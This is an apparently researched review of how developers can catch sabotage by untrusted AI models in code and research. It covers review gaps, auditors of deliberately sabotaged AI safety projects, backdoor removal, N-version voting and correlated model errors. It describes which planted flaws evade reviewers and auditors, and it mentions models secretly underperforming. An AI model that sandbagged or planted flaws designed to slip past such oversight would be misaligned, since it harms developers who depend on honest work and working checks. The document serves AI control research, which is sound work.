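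It is also unclear whether AI-written code gets less review in AI developers' own projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of pull requests formally reviewed by someone other than the author was typically lower for AI-written ones, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so it may be largely due to a few prolific contributors whose work is rarely reviewed. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other changes.

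Studies differ on whether AI-written changes attract more or less discussion than human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found less, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found more comments for four of the five agents it examined. Both found that agents' pull requests were merged faster. The second paper suggests that agents may receive smaller and better-defined tasks, in which case faster merging need not mean careless review.

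### What evidence reviewers ask for

Reviewers say they are warier of AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 53% had high or very high initial trust that human-written changes were correct, compared with about 16% for AI-written changes. For AI-written code, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was what most often satisfied them that they had checked a change enough to approve it, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage.

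They also reported being stricter with AI-written code when doubts remained. If they could not verify part of a change in the time available, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request and 19.4% would block a human-written one. Unclear ownership was a more common reason to pause the review of AI-written code than of human-written code, since someone has to answer for the change and maintain it later.

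If reviewers really work this way, it is a good defence against a proposer that writes its own tests and explanations. But these are questionnaire answers, and stated wariness may not always change decisions, since the AI label had no clear effect in the experiment by Singh and colleagues. Reasoning through the critical cases is also slow.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects they examined on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

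### How security-related changes fare

Security fixes ought to receive the closest reading, because a small mistake in one can create a vulnerability instead of fixing it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identified 675 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 written by coding agents, mostly in 2025. Projects merged 52.4% of the 675 and closed 32.4% without merging, and the rest were still open.

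The researchers then ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after the change. It raised at least one new alert for 104 of the 675 pull requests. New alerts were about equally common among merged pull requests (51 of 354, or 14%) and rejected ones (29 of 219, or 13%), which suggests that reviewers were not filtering out the kinds of flaw that Semgrep detects.

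An alert can be a false alarm, and a reviewer may have rightly judged the code harmless. The comparison also ignores how many alerts each change raised, and projects did reject the change with the most, 109. Still, the comparison gives little sign that acceptance depended on this kind of problem. Rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. The requester's past success strongly predicted acceptance. Relying on past success is risky when the contributor is an untrusted model, though it is reasonable with honest contributors.

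### More changes than people can read

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents (140 of 202) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. When they reviewed an agent's code, 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool, although half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey platform and did not aim for a representative sample, so the percentages are only a rough guide to developers in general.

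*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the same pressure from company records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

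AI tools may not account for all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, their main estimate of the gain was a factor of 1.46. They warn that its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle, because the total grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5.

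As a result, the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these figures don't prove that reviewers stopped paying attention. But a reviewer with twice as many changes and no extra time has to spend less time on each.

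Pull requests labeled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, so reviewers were not giving them lighter treatment. The data come from one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and firms that adopt the tools more slowly may see less strain on reviewers.

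### Why a flat revert rate does not measure hidden flaws

The company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier one) declined slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

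The merge rate says little about quality once the review itself has become more lenient. A revert is better evidence because it comes after people have used the code, but several things have to happen first. Somebody must notice the harm, trace it to the change, and decide to undo the change instead of patching it:

P(revert, given a harmful change) = P(noticed) × P(traced, once noticed) × P(undone, once traced).

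All three probabilities may be high for a bug that crashes the login page, but the first is close to zero for a backdoor whose trigger has not yet occurred, which makes their product close to zero too.

Harmful changes may also be too rare to noticeably affect the revert rate. Suppose a company accepts 10,000 changes and reverts 200 of them for ordinary reasons, a rate of 2%. If another 10 contain backdoors that nobody notices, the rate stays at 2%. Even if engineers found and reverted all 10, it would rise only to 2.1%, which could easily be mistaken for normal variation.

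The revert rate can fall even as oversight gets worse, because people who read less of the code may notice fewer of its flaws and so revert fewer changes.

### Models as reviewers

AI models now do much of the code review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%, and review bots wrote about half of all comments. Late in the study period, the company began accepting some changes with only AI review and automatic approval.

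These figures measure how many changes a model read, not how many flaws it found. He and colleagues write that the automated reviewers replacing people "are only beginning to be evaluated". Anthropic reported a catch rate of about a third for the bugs behind past incidents but no false-alarm rate, which is needed to interpret that result because a model that flagged every change would catch every bug.

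With so many changes to review, even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of extra work. A hundred developers working at the company's April 2026 pace would open about 4,430 pull requests a month, and at 84% coverage a model would review about 3,720 of them. If 1% of those (37) contain a serious bug and the model catches a third, it would find about 12. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 37 harmless changes, or three for every bug it catches. With a rate of 10%, it would flag about 370, or roughly 30 for every bug it catches.

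A reviewing model adds less protection if it tends to miss the same bugs that the proposing model often writes. Adding reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, so any estimate of how much review is enough has to account for how much their mistakes overlap.

### From accidental flaws to deliberate ones

Nearly all of this evidence concerns accidental flaws, and the results may not carry over to sabotage. Even researchers who planted flaws, such as Braz and colleagues, imitated common mistakes. A proposer that wanted to do harm could choose the type of flaw. In the Braz study, 66 of 146 reviewers (45%) found the vulnerability in the first review across both versions of the code, but the rate would have been about 21% if the proposer had always chosen the unchecked quantity. A large codebase offers many more types of flaw, some of them probably harder to find than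 the two in that study. For a developer worried about sabotage, the lowest catch rate for any serious type of flaw is therefore a better guide than the average.

Deliberate flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones in one respect, because a saboteur has a purpose and reviewers can concentrate on the systems where a flaw would do the most damage. They can also read with sabotage in mind. The warning in the experiment by Braz and colleagues raised the share of reviewers who found the SQL injection from 65% to 81%, but the share who found the unchecked quantity rose only from 21% to 32%. Suspicion seems to help most with flaws that reviewers already know how to recognise. Better estimates have to come from experiments in which researchers plant sabotage for reviewers to find, as some have done in audits of machine learning projects.

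## How reliably auditors find sabotage in research

An auditor of research checks whether a conclusion follows from the work behind it, usually with access to the code, the results and some record of how the researcher reached it. Auditing is harder than code review, which checks whether a program behaves as it should, because nobody knows the right conclusion in advance.

### Why research is harder to check than code

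A false finding that a training method doesn't work may go uncorrected for years, because the people who believe it stop using the method. By contrast, if a billing program charges the wrong amount, some customer will eventually complain.

Auditors can rerun a study to check it for sabotage, but honest researchers can get different results from the same data. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and differences in how the teams designed their statistical tests explained very little of the variation. Machine learning experiments probably leave less room for interpretation than social surveys do,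 but getting a different result from a rerun is still weak evidence of sabotage.

A weak experimental design can also be an honest choice. Researchers have limited time and money, so they test small models, try a few settings and skip some comparisons. An auditor may be able to show that a better experiment was possible, but not that the researcher avoided it on purpose.

AI systems that do research make questionable choices even when nobody asks them to do harm. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the written paper. Both sometimes generated their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those that scored well on the test data, which makes a method look better than it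 is.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model judge whether projects contained problems of this kind. It was right 51% of the time when it saw only the finished paper, about the same as chance, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code.

Human experts also miss most of the errors in a written paper. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Before training, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in a paper. Training seems to help only slightly. A Cochrane review of evidence up to 2022, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors and untrained reviewers found 2.7, but it rates the evidence for that difference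 as low-certainty.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on language models. In each of its 713 cases, a model had taken a paper from a leading machine learning conference and inserted an error that undermined a key claim. GPT 5, the best of the five models tested, located the error in its top three guesses in 19.2% of cases and in its top ten in 39.1%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better. Every paper contained an inserted error, so the test could not measure how often a model would report an error in a sound paper.

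### Measuring suspicion with AUROC

To test auditors on sabotage, researchers mix sabotaged and honest projects and ask for a probability that each one is sabotaged. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate then depend on how high a probability has to be before a project counts as flagged. *AUROC* summarises the auditor's performance without fixing that threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

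AUROC = P(sabotaged project rated higher) + ½ × P(tie).

(The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.)

Suppose an auditor gives three sabotaged projects ratings of 80%, 60% and 40%, and three honest ones 60%, 30% and 20%. There are nine ways to pair a sabotaged project with an honest one:

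| | Honest, rated 60% | Honest, rated 30% | Honest, rated 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged, rated 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sabotaged, rated 60% | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Sabotaged, rated 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect auditor would score 1. With a threshold of 40%, this auditor would catch all three sabotaged projects and raise one false alarm. At 70%, it would raise no false alarms but catch only one sabotaged project.

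AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so an auditor who halved every probability would get the same score. AUROC also doesn't show whether the auditor knows what is wrong. A developer needs to know the flaw to repair a project, so studies of research sabotage also measure how often auditors identify it.

### From published code to new experiments

In April 2026 Gan, Bhatt and colleagues released Auditing Sabotage Bench, a set of test cases built from nine machine learning codebases. It tests whether auditors can detect sabotage in research code and identify a fix. Building such a test from existing code takes much less work, because somebody has already done the research and the original result is known.

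In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) point out that model auditors tested on published code may recognise it from their training and remember the correct result. They could then notice that a result was wrong without having found anything suspicious in the code. The paper also argues that controlled tests of this kind can restrict the saboteur unrealistically, for example to low-level changes in the code. Three of the researchers had worked on the April benchmark, so they knew its weaknesses well.

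Their own study, published in November 2026, avoided the familiarity problem by using new research on 10 unanswered questions in AI safety, each small enough for a project of less than two weeks. An expert human researcher played the saboteur because current models cannot do all such work alone and do not appear to sabotage it unprompted, although some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

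The researcher first tried to answer each of the ten questions honestly. For nine of them, the researcher then started again, aiming for a different main conclusion, and did this twice for three of the nine. This produced 10 honest and 12 sabotaged research records, each containing the final report, the code, the results, and a log of file changes and terminal commands.

The sabotage changed the conclusions. Three models rated how far each sabotaged report's answer differed from the honest one's, from 0 (equivalent) to 10 (opposite or fabricated), and the average ratings ranged from 5.3 to 8.9. The researcher planted 33 flaws across the 12 sabotaged records. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, meaning that unless someone fixed the flaw, the correct conclusion could not be recovered without significant distortion.

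Twenty-five people with varying experience in machine learning then carried out 104 audits, three to six per record. They knew each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They could use AI agents released by June 2026, run new experiments without a spending limit, and read two audits of the same record by Claude Opus 4.8. Each person had 90 minutes per audit, not counting time spent waiting for experiments or writing up. After every 30 minutes, they gave a probability of sabotage and five specific guesses about what was wrong, each with a proposed fix.

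### How the human auditors did

The human auditors reached an AUROC of 0.59. Shenoy and colleagues randomly resampled the experiments and auditors 4,000 times and recalculated the score, which gave a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. This interval includes 0.5, so the auditors may have done no better than guessing. The auditors' median estimate of the probability of sabotage was 54% for sabotaged records and 40% for honest ones.

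No threshold gave a good trade-off between catching sabotage and raising false alarms:

| Probability needed to flag a record | Catch rate (55 audits of sabotaged records) | False-alarm rate (49 audits of honest records) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 flagged (82%) | 36 flagged (73%) |
| 50% | 30 flagged (55%) | 17 flagged (35%) |
| 70% | 12 flagged (22%) | 10 flagged (20%) |

In the last row, auditors were almost as likely to be fairly sure of sabotage when a record was honest as when it was sabotaged. Their probabilities were also slightly less accurate, by average squared error, than if they had answered 50% every time.

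Auditors did worse at finding the specific flaws. An auditor "fully identified" a flaw if the auditor's proposed fix would have resolved it, whatever probability the auditor gave to that guess. Counting each planted flaw once for every auditor who examined the record containing it gives 155 cases. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 27 of them (17%), partly identified it in 14 (9%) and missed it in 114 (74%). In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor did not even partly identify a major flaw.

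Auditors who found one flaw did not always find the others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two major flaws. A developer who fixed only the flaw they identified would still have a misleading result.

More time may have helped a little. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90, but the 95% interval for the change runs from -0.13 to +0.24. Auditors also abandoned some correct findings. Of the 22 full identifications in the 30-minute reports, only 13 were still full at the end.

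Auditors were not consistently more suspicious of the sabotaged reports that differed most from the honest ones. They also did not clearly improve with practice, and those who reported more experience in machine learning or AI safety did not clearly do better. The study had only 25 auditors, some of whom did a single audit, so it could easily have missed an effect of practice or experience. Shenoy and colleagues think people with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

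### How the model auditors did

Nine models each audited the same 22 records under two different sets of instructions. They received the same materials as the human auditors except the Opus 4.8 audits, and they could not run experiments. The three models that identified flaws best were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The identification score in the table is an average over all 33 planted flaws, with half credit for partial identifications.

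| Auditor | AUROC | Planted flaws fully identified | Identification score | Lead over humans in identification score, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% | 10.6 (−0.7 to 21.4) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% | 15.2 (−2.3 to 31.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 31.8% | 9.9 (−3.2 to 21.7) |

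The study makes it likely that these three models are better than people at finding flaws, since each outscored the humans in at least 94% of the resamples. It does not establish this, because all three intervals in the last column barely include zero. The advantage in AUROC is less certain, with intervals of −0.11 to 0.39 for Astra's lead and −0.04 to 0.33 for Fable 5.1's.

Shenoy and colleagues had developed the models' instructions on the first four projects, which could have inflated the models' scores. Without those projects, the strongest models kept their lead, with AUROCs of 0.79 for Fable 5.1 and 0.75 for Astra, while the human AUROC fell to 0.51. But the size of the shift after removing four projects also shows that all these scores depend heavily on which projects the study included.

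Weaker models scored near or below the human level. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, had an identification score of 11.8% on major flaws, compared with 25.2% for humans. Across the nine models, general capability correlated strongly with the identification score (r = 0.84) and less strongly with AUROC (r = 0.59). This is a problem for developers who want a trusted model to do the auditing, because the models that seem best at finding sabotage are the newest, and developers have the same reasons to distrust them as they do the model that proposed the change.

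The human auditors could use only AI tools released by June 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 came out, so the comparison between people and models is also partly between older and newer models. People working with Astra or Fable 5.1 might have scored higher.

Better tools might not be enough, because the auditors did not make full use of the help they had. They started with two audits by Opus 4.8. A single audit of this kind scored 27.9% on major flaws, slightly more than the 25.2% that people scored after 90 minutes of further work. The best answers from the two audits combined would have scored 38.2%. Most auditors left correct diagnoses out of their final reports, probably because they could not tell them from the wrong ones in the same audits.

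### Combining several audits

Different auditors often found different flaws. To measure how much combining audits could help, Shenoy and colleagues pooled audits of the same record, giving each flaw the best grade it received in any of them. The average identification score was 21.9% for one human audit, 33.9% for two, and 47.0% for all the human audits of a record.

If auditors succeeded or failed independently and every flaw were equally hard to find, two audits would have scored about 39%. The actual gains are smaller. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so a second auditor often finds the same ones as the first.

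Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not identified, even partly, by any human auditor. Combining every human and model audit still left 13 flaws that nobody had fully identified, five of them major. Models and people did complement each other to some extent, as Sol fully identified two flaws that no person had, and people fully identified one that no model had.

Pooling the two audits by the same model also raised the identification score, from 37.1% to 45.5% for Fable 5.1 and from 32.6% to 42.4% for Astra, close to the score for all the human audits of a record. Model audits are much easier to repeat than human ones, so they may be the more practical way to get a second opinion.

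For a fixed amount of human time, several short audits seem better than one long one. Three 30-minute audits by different people scored 39.0% on major flaws when pooled, compared with 25.2% for one 90-minute audit. But nobody tested this directly, and the auditors, who all knew they had 90 minutes, might have worked differently with only 30.

All the pooled scores depend on someone picking out the correct guesses. The study did this by checking each guess against the list of planted flaws, which a developer would not have. On sabotaged records, the human auditors made 64 guesses that matched a planted flaw and 195 that did not, and their median confidence was only slightly higher for the correct guesses (30%, against 20%). Pooling more audits also adds more wrong guesses.

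A developer could test each guess by applying the proposed fix and rerunning the experiment. If the conclusion changed, the flaw mattered, whether or not anyone had planted it. But some reruns are expensive, and Shenoy and colleagues did not measure how often the proposed fixes would have restored the right answer. Some of the unmatched guesses may also have corrected honest mistakes.

### How the test differed from real use

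The study had 10 projects and one saboteur, so it is better evidence that research sabotage can escape a serious audit than of how often it would. Another saboteur might have made changes that were easier or harder to spot, and a model might sabotage research differently from a person.

Some conditions made the auditors' task harder than it would be in practice. The most important is that the saboteur had already done each experiment honestly and knew the result. A real saboteur with a new question would often have to guess it, and guessing is difficult. Before six of the experiments, researchers predicted the answers to the main subquestions, and on average only 39.8% of their predictions were fully correct. Ten AI models did about as well. Knowing the honest result seems to have mattered, because in seven of the ten sabotaged records with written plans, the saboteur added major flaws that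 were not in the original plan. (The difficulty of prediction also limits the auditors, who cannot treat a surprising result as strong evidence of sabotage.)

The saboteur also had unlimited time to think, while the auditors had an hour and a half to understand an unfamiliar project that had taken days or weeks. A developer's own staff would often know the subject and could spend longer on an important result. The logs left out the researcher's private reasoning and conversations with coding agents, whereas a developer might be able to read at least some of the proposing model's reasoning. The model auditors could not run experiments, which might have helped them confirm or rule out their suspicions.

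Other conditions made the task easier. The auditors knew that about half of the records were sabotaged, so they had good reason to keep looking. Sabotage would presumably be much rarer in real use, so nearly every flag would be wrong at these false-alarm rates. After each audit, the auditors learned whether the record was sabotaged and what the flaws were, which real auditors might never find out. They also had unlimited computing power and gave each record more attention than any developer could give to every project.

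The saboteur also had to attack every assigned question, whereas a real one could do honest work whenever sabotage looked too risky. To see how much this matters, Shenoy and colleagues used the saboteur's ratings, made before seeing any audits, of how easy each attack would be to catch. In the two attacks rated hardest to catch, no human or model auditor identified any of the planted flaws, even partly. But people did not find those records less suspicious overall. Their AUROC on these two attacks was 0.75, although two attacks are too few for a reliable estimate.

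## Rewriting or regenerating a change instead of judging it

A developer may be able to remove a flaw from a proposed change even without being able to find it. Trusted editing tries to do this by having a trusted model rewrite the change, and resampling by having the proposing model write it again. AI control researchers have tested both methods in experiments where the proposing model tries to sabotage its work. The underlying ideas are much older, and computer scientists have worked out in some detail when they succeed.

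### Correcting a program that is usually right

*Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum, 1994) showed how to get right answers from a program that is sometimes wrong, without finding where it goes wrong. A *self-corrector* replaces a wrong answer with the right one, whereas the program checkers described earlier only reject it.

The simplest case is a *linear* function, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all inputs x and y. It follows that, for any number r,

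f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To compute f(x) with an untrusted program P, the developer picks r at random, runs P on x + r and on r, and subtracts the two results. The developer repeats this with new values of r and takes the majority answer.

Suppose f multiplies a whole number by 7 and keeps only the last two digits, so there are 100 possible inputs and f(20) = 40. The program P computes f correctly on 99 of them but returns 0 for the input 20. The method can still find f(20) by picking a random r and subtracting P(r) from P(20 + r). With r = 37, P(57) = 99 and P(37) = 59, and the difference is 40. The method fails only if r is 0 or 20, because it then runs P on the bad input. One try is therefore right 98% of the time, and a majority of five tries is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

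The method works for every x because if r is equally likely to be any input, so is x + r. When P errs on a fraction e of inputs, each of the two runs is wrong with probability e, so the difference is wrong with probability at most 2e, even if P errs on x itself.

| Share of inputs on which P errs | Chance that one try is wrong (at most) | Majority of 5 | Majority of 21 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
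| 1% | 2% | 0.008% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0001% | practically 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 32% | 17% | 2% |

Warmbrand (2003) works through the case in the last row in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. P is right on four-fifths of inputs and each try is right at least three-fifths of the time, so the majority answer still becomes reliable, but only after many tries. If P errs on a quarter of inputs or more, the bound no longer guarantees that the majority will be right.

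The developer therefore has to know that P is right on most inputs, and can test this without knowing any right answers. A *self-tester* picks random x and y and checks that P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). A program that always returned 0 would pass this test, so the self-tester also checks that raising the input by 1 changes the output by the right amount (7 in the example).

This method works best against a backdoor with a rare trigger. Random testing almost never finds such a backdoor, as the earlier formula showed, but the majority answer is reliable because the trigger is rare. The proof assumes that P's answer to one query doesn't depend on earlier queries, so a cautious developer would run each query on a fresh copy of the program.

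Self-correctors also exist for multiplying integers, polynomials and some kinds of matrices, and for the modular exponentiation used in cryptography. Most software lacks the structure they need. For example, nobody can work out how a billing system should treat one customer by combining how it treats random other customers.

### Removing backdoors without finding them

Trained models are a harder case because some backdoors in them are undetectable in principle. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that a defender can sometimes remove such backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to hand-washing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

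Suppose an outside company supplies a model that predicts a number from n measurements, and the true relationship is close to linear. The attacker chooses an input x on which the model gives a false prediction. The measurements lie within a limited range, so the random shift by r fails here because x + r may fall outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points in the range that lie on a straight line with x. Each point, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, so the model is probably accurate at both. The defender draws a line through the two predictions, reads off the value at x, repeats this with new points and takes the median.

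This procedure needs no correct examples, and its number of queries does not grow with n. Training a new linear model would take at least on the order of n examples. This difference matters because a defender with enough data and computing power could discard the suspect model and train another.

A different construction produces a whole clean model. It works when the inputs are yes-or-no values and the right answers depend mainly on a limited number of patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then estimates the weight of each from fresh data. The new model is practically the same whether or not the original had a backdoor.

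All of this assumes that the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of these pattern-based functions, and that the inputs follow a known distribution. The attacker may control the model and choose the input, but must not control the real-world data. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a random sample.

Accuracy also drops, because extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic linear version with 100 measurements, the corrected prediction is guaranteed to be within one unit of the ideal one only if the suspect model is within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. The loss of accuracy grows much faster for higher-degree polynomials.

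Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Nobody has shown that the right answers to a request for code have any of these simple forms, so the method offers no way to clean a coding model. It does show why slightly varied inputs are a poor substitute for random ones. An older defence queries the model at points near x and combines the answers, but a backdoor can affect every point near x. For the same reason, asking a proposer for the same change in slightly different words is unlikely to give a developer much protection.

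### Independently written programs that fail together

When a problem has no helpful structure, the developer can have several authors solve it separately. In *N-version programming*, several programs written from one specification run side by side on every input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000, and fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. Because all the versions keep running in daily use, the others can outvote a version with a backdoor when its trigger arrives, even if the trigger never turned up during testing.

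In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the specification with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

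Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as many, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

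Knight and Leveson suggest that different people make mistakes in the same places because some parts of a problem are harder. They also suggest that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes, so the ones that survive are mostly those that people share. If so, a proposal loop with good tests would have the same problem, because the flaws that reach the comparison stage would be the ones a second author is most likely to repeat.

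The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized it, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence where the required failure rates are extremely low.

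### How often language models make the same mistake

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested 23 models, running in five agent systems, with each of three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. On one million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to confuse the smallest circle that contains three points with the circle that passes through all three. It appeared in programs from several agents and in all three languages.

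Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, and there were also exactly 419 joint failures within each language. A single shared mistake probably caused nearly all the failures that remained after voting.

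For resampling, the most useful comparison is between several programs from one model and several from different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with 12 models and 224 programming-contest problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, that share was only 24%. Changing the style of the instructions made little difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest ones a problem allows, where a second opinion would be especially useful.

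The study tested mostly small or older models and none of the largest current systems. Its problems were also unusually clear, each with one correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues expect independence to be even less likely in ordinary software, where requirements are vague.

Models share errors outside programming too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so, as with the pooled audits of research, the right answer was nearly always among the answers given, but voting often failed to select it.

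In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models answered 568 forecasting questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. If all forecasters have errors of similar size and ρ is the correlation between any two, averaging three forecasts leaves this share of the error variance:

(1 + 2ρ) / 3.

Averaging three independent forecasts would remove 67% of the variance. With three people whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging would remove 53%, and with three models whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.77, it removes only 15%.

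Researchers disagree on whether better models' errors are more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models were more likely to make the same errors, as were models from the same developer or with the same architecture. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The measures differ, since two models can pick the same wrong option in a test even if their programs would fail on different inputs. The effect of a common developer matters in practice because a company that wants a trusted model to rewrite a proposal will often use one of its own older models.

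### What a rewrite can lose

All these measurements concern honest errors. A trusted model that rewrites a change from scratch will not copy a planted flaw, though it may introduce the same type of flaw by accident if models commonly make that mistake. It will also make mistakes that the proposer would have avoided. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, among programs that passed a basic screen, 80% of those from the strongest model were fully correct, compared with less than 30% of those from the weakest models. Suppose a developer has 1,000 changes for similar problems from the strongest model, 10 of them sabotaged. If one of the weakest models rewrote all 1,000, the 10 planted flaws would disappear, but there would be roughly 500 more failures than before.

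An editor that starts from the proposal should lose much less than this, because it can keep the parts that work, but those parts may contain the flaw. The more the editor changes, the less likely a hidden flaw is to survive, but the less of the proposal's quality it preserves.

Choosing whether to keep or replace code is hardest when the model that proposed it is most useful. In Anthropic's speed test, Mythos Preview made the training code far faster than Claude Opus 4 did. If the older model edited the newer one's code, it could either keep the unusual steps that produced the extra speed without being able to verify them, or replace them with simpler, slower ones.

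The developer can measure some of the loss by running the original and the rewrite on the same tests. If they score about the same, accepting the rewrite loses little. If the rewrite is much worse, people can focus on the part of the original that made the difference. Rewriting also doesn't have to cover everything. Knight and Leveson thought that few projects could afford to duplicate all their software, and that engineers would more likely separate out the most critical functions and protect those.

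Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made each version much cheaper, but they have not made it easier for people to work out why two versions disagree.

### Comparing drafts from the same proposer

If a model sabotages one draft in 20 at random, replacing its draft with a fresh one leaves the risk at 5%, because the new draft is as likely to contain sabotage as the old one. Any benefit has to come from comparing drafts. The chance that three independent drafts all contain sabotage is one in 8,000, so at least one will nearly always be free of sabotage and can be compared with the others.

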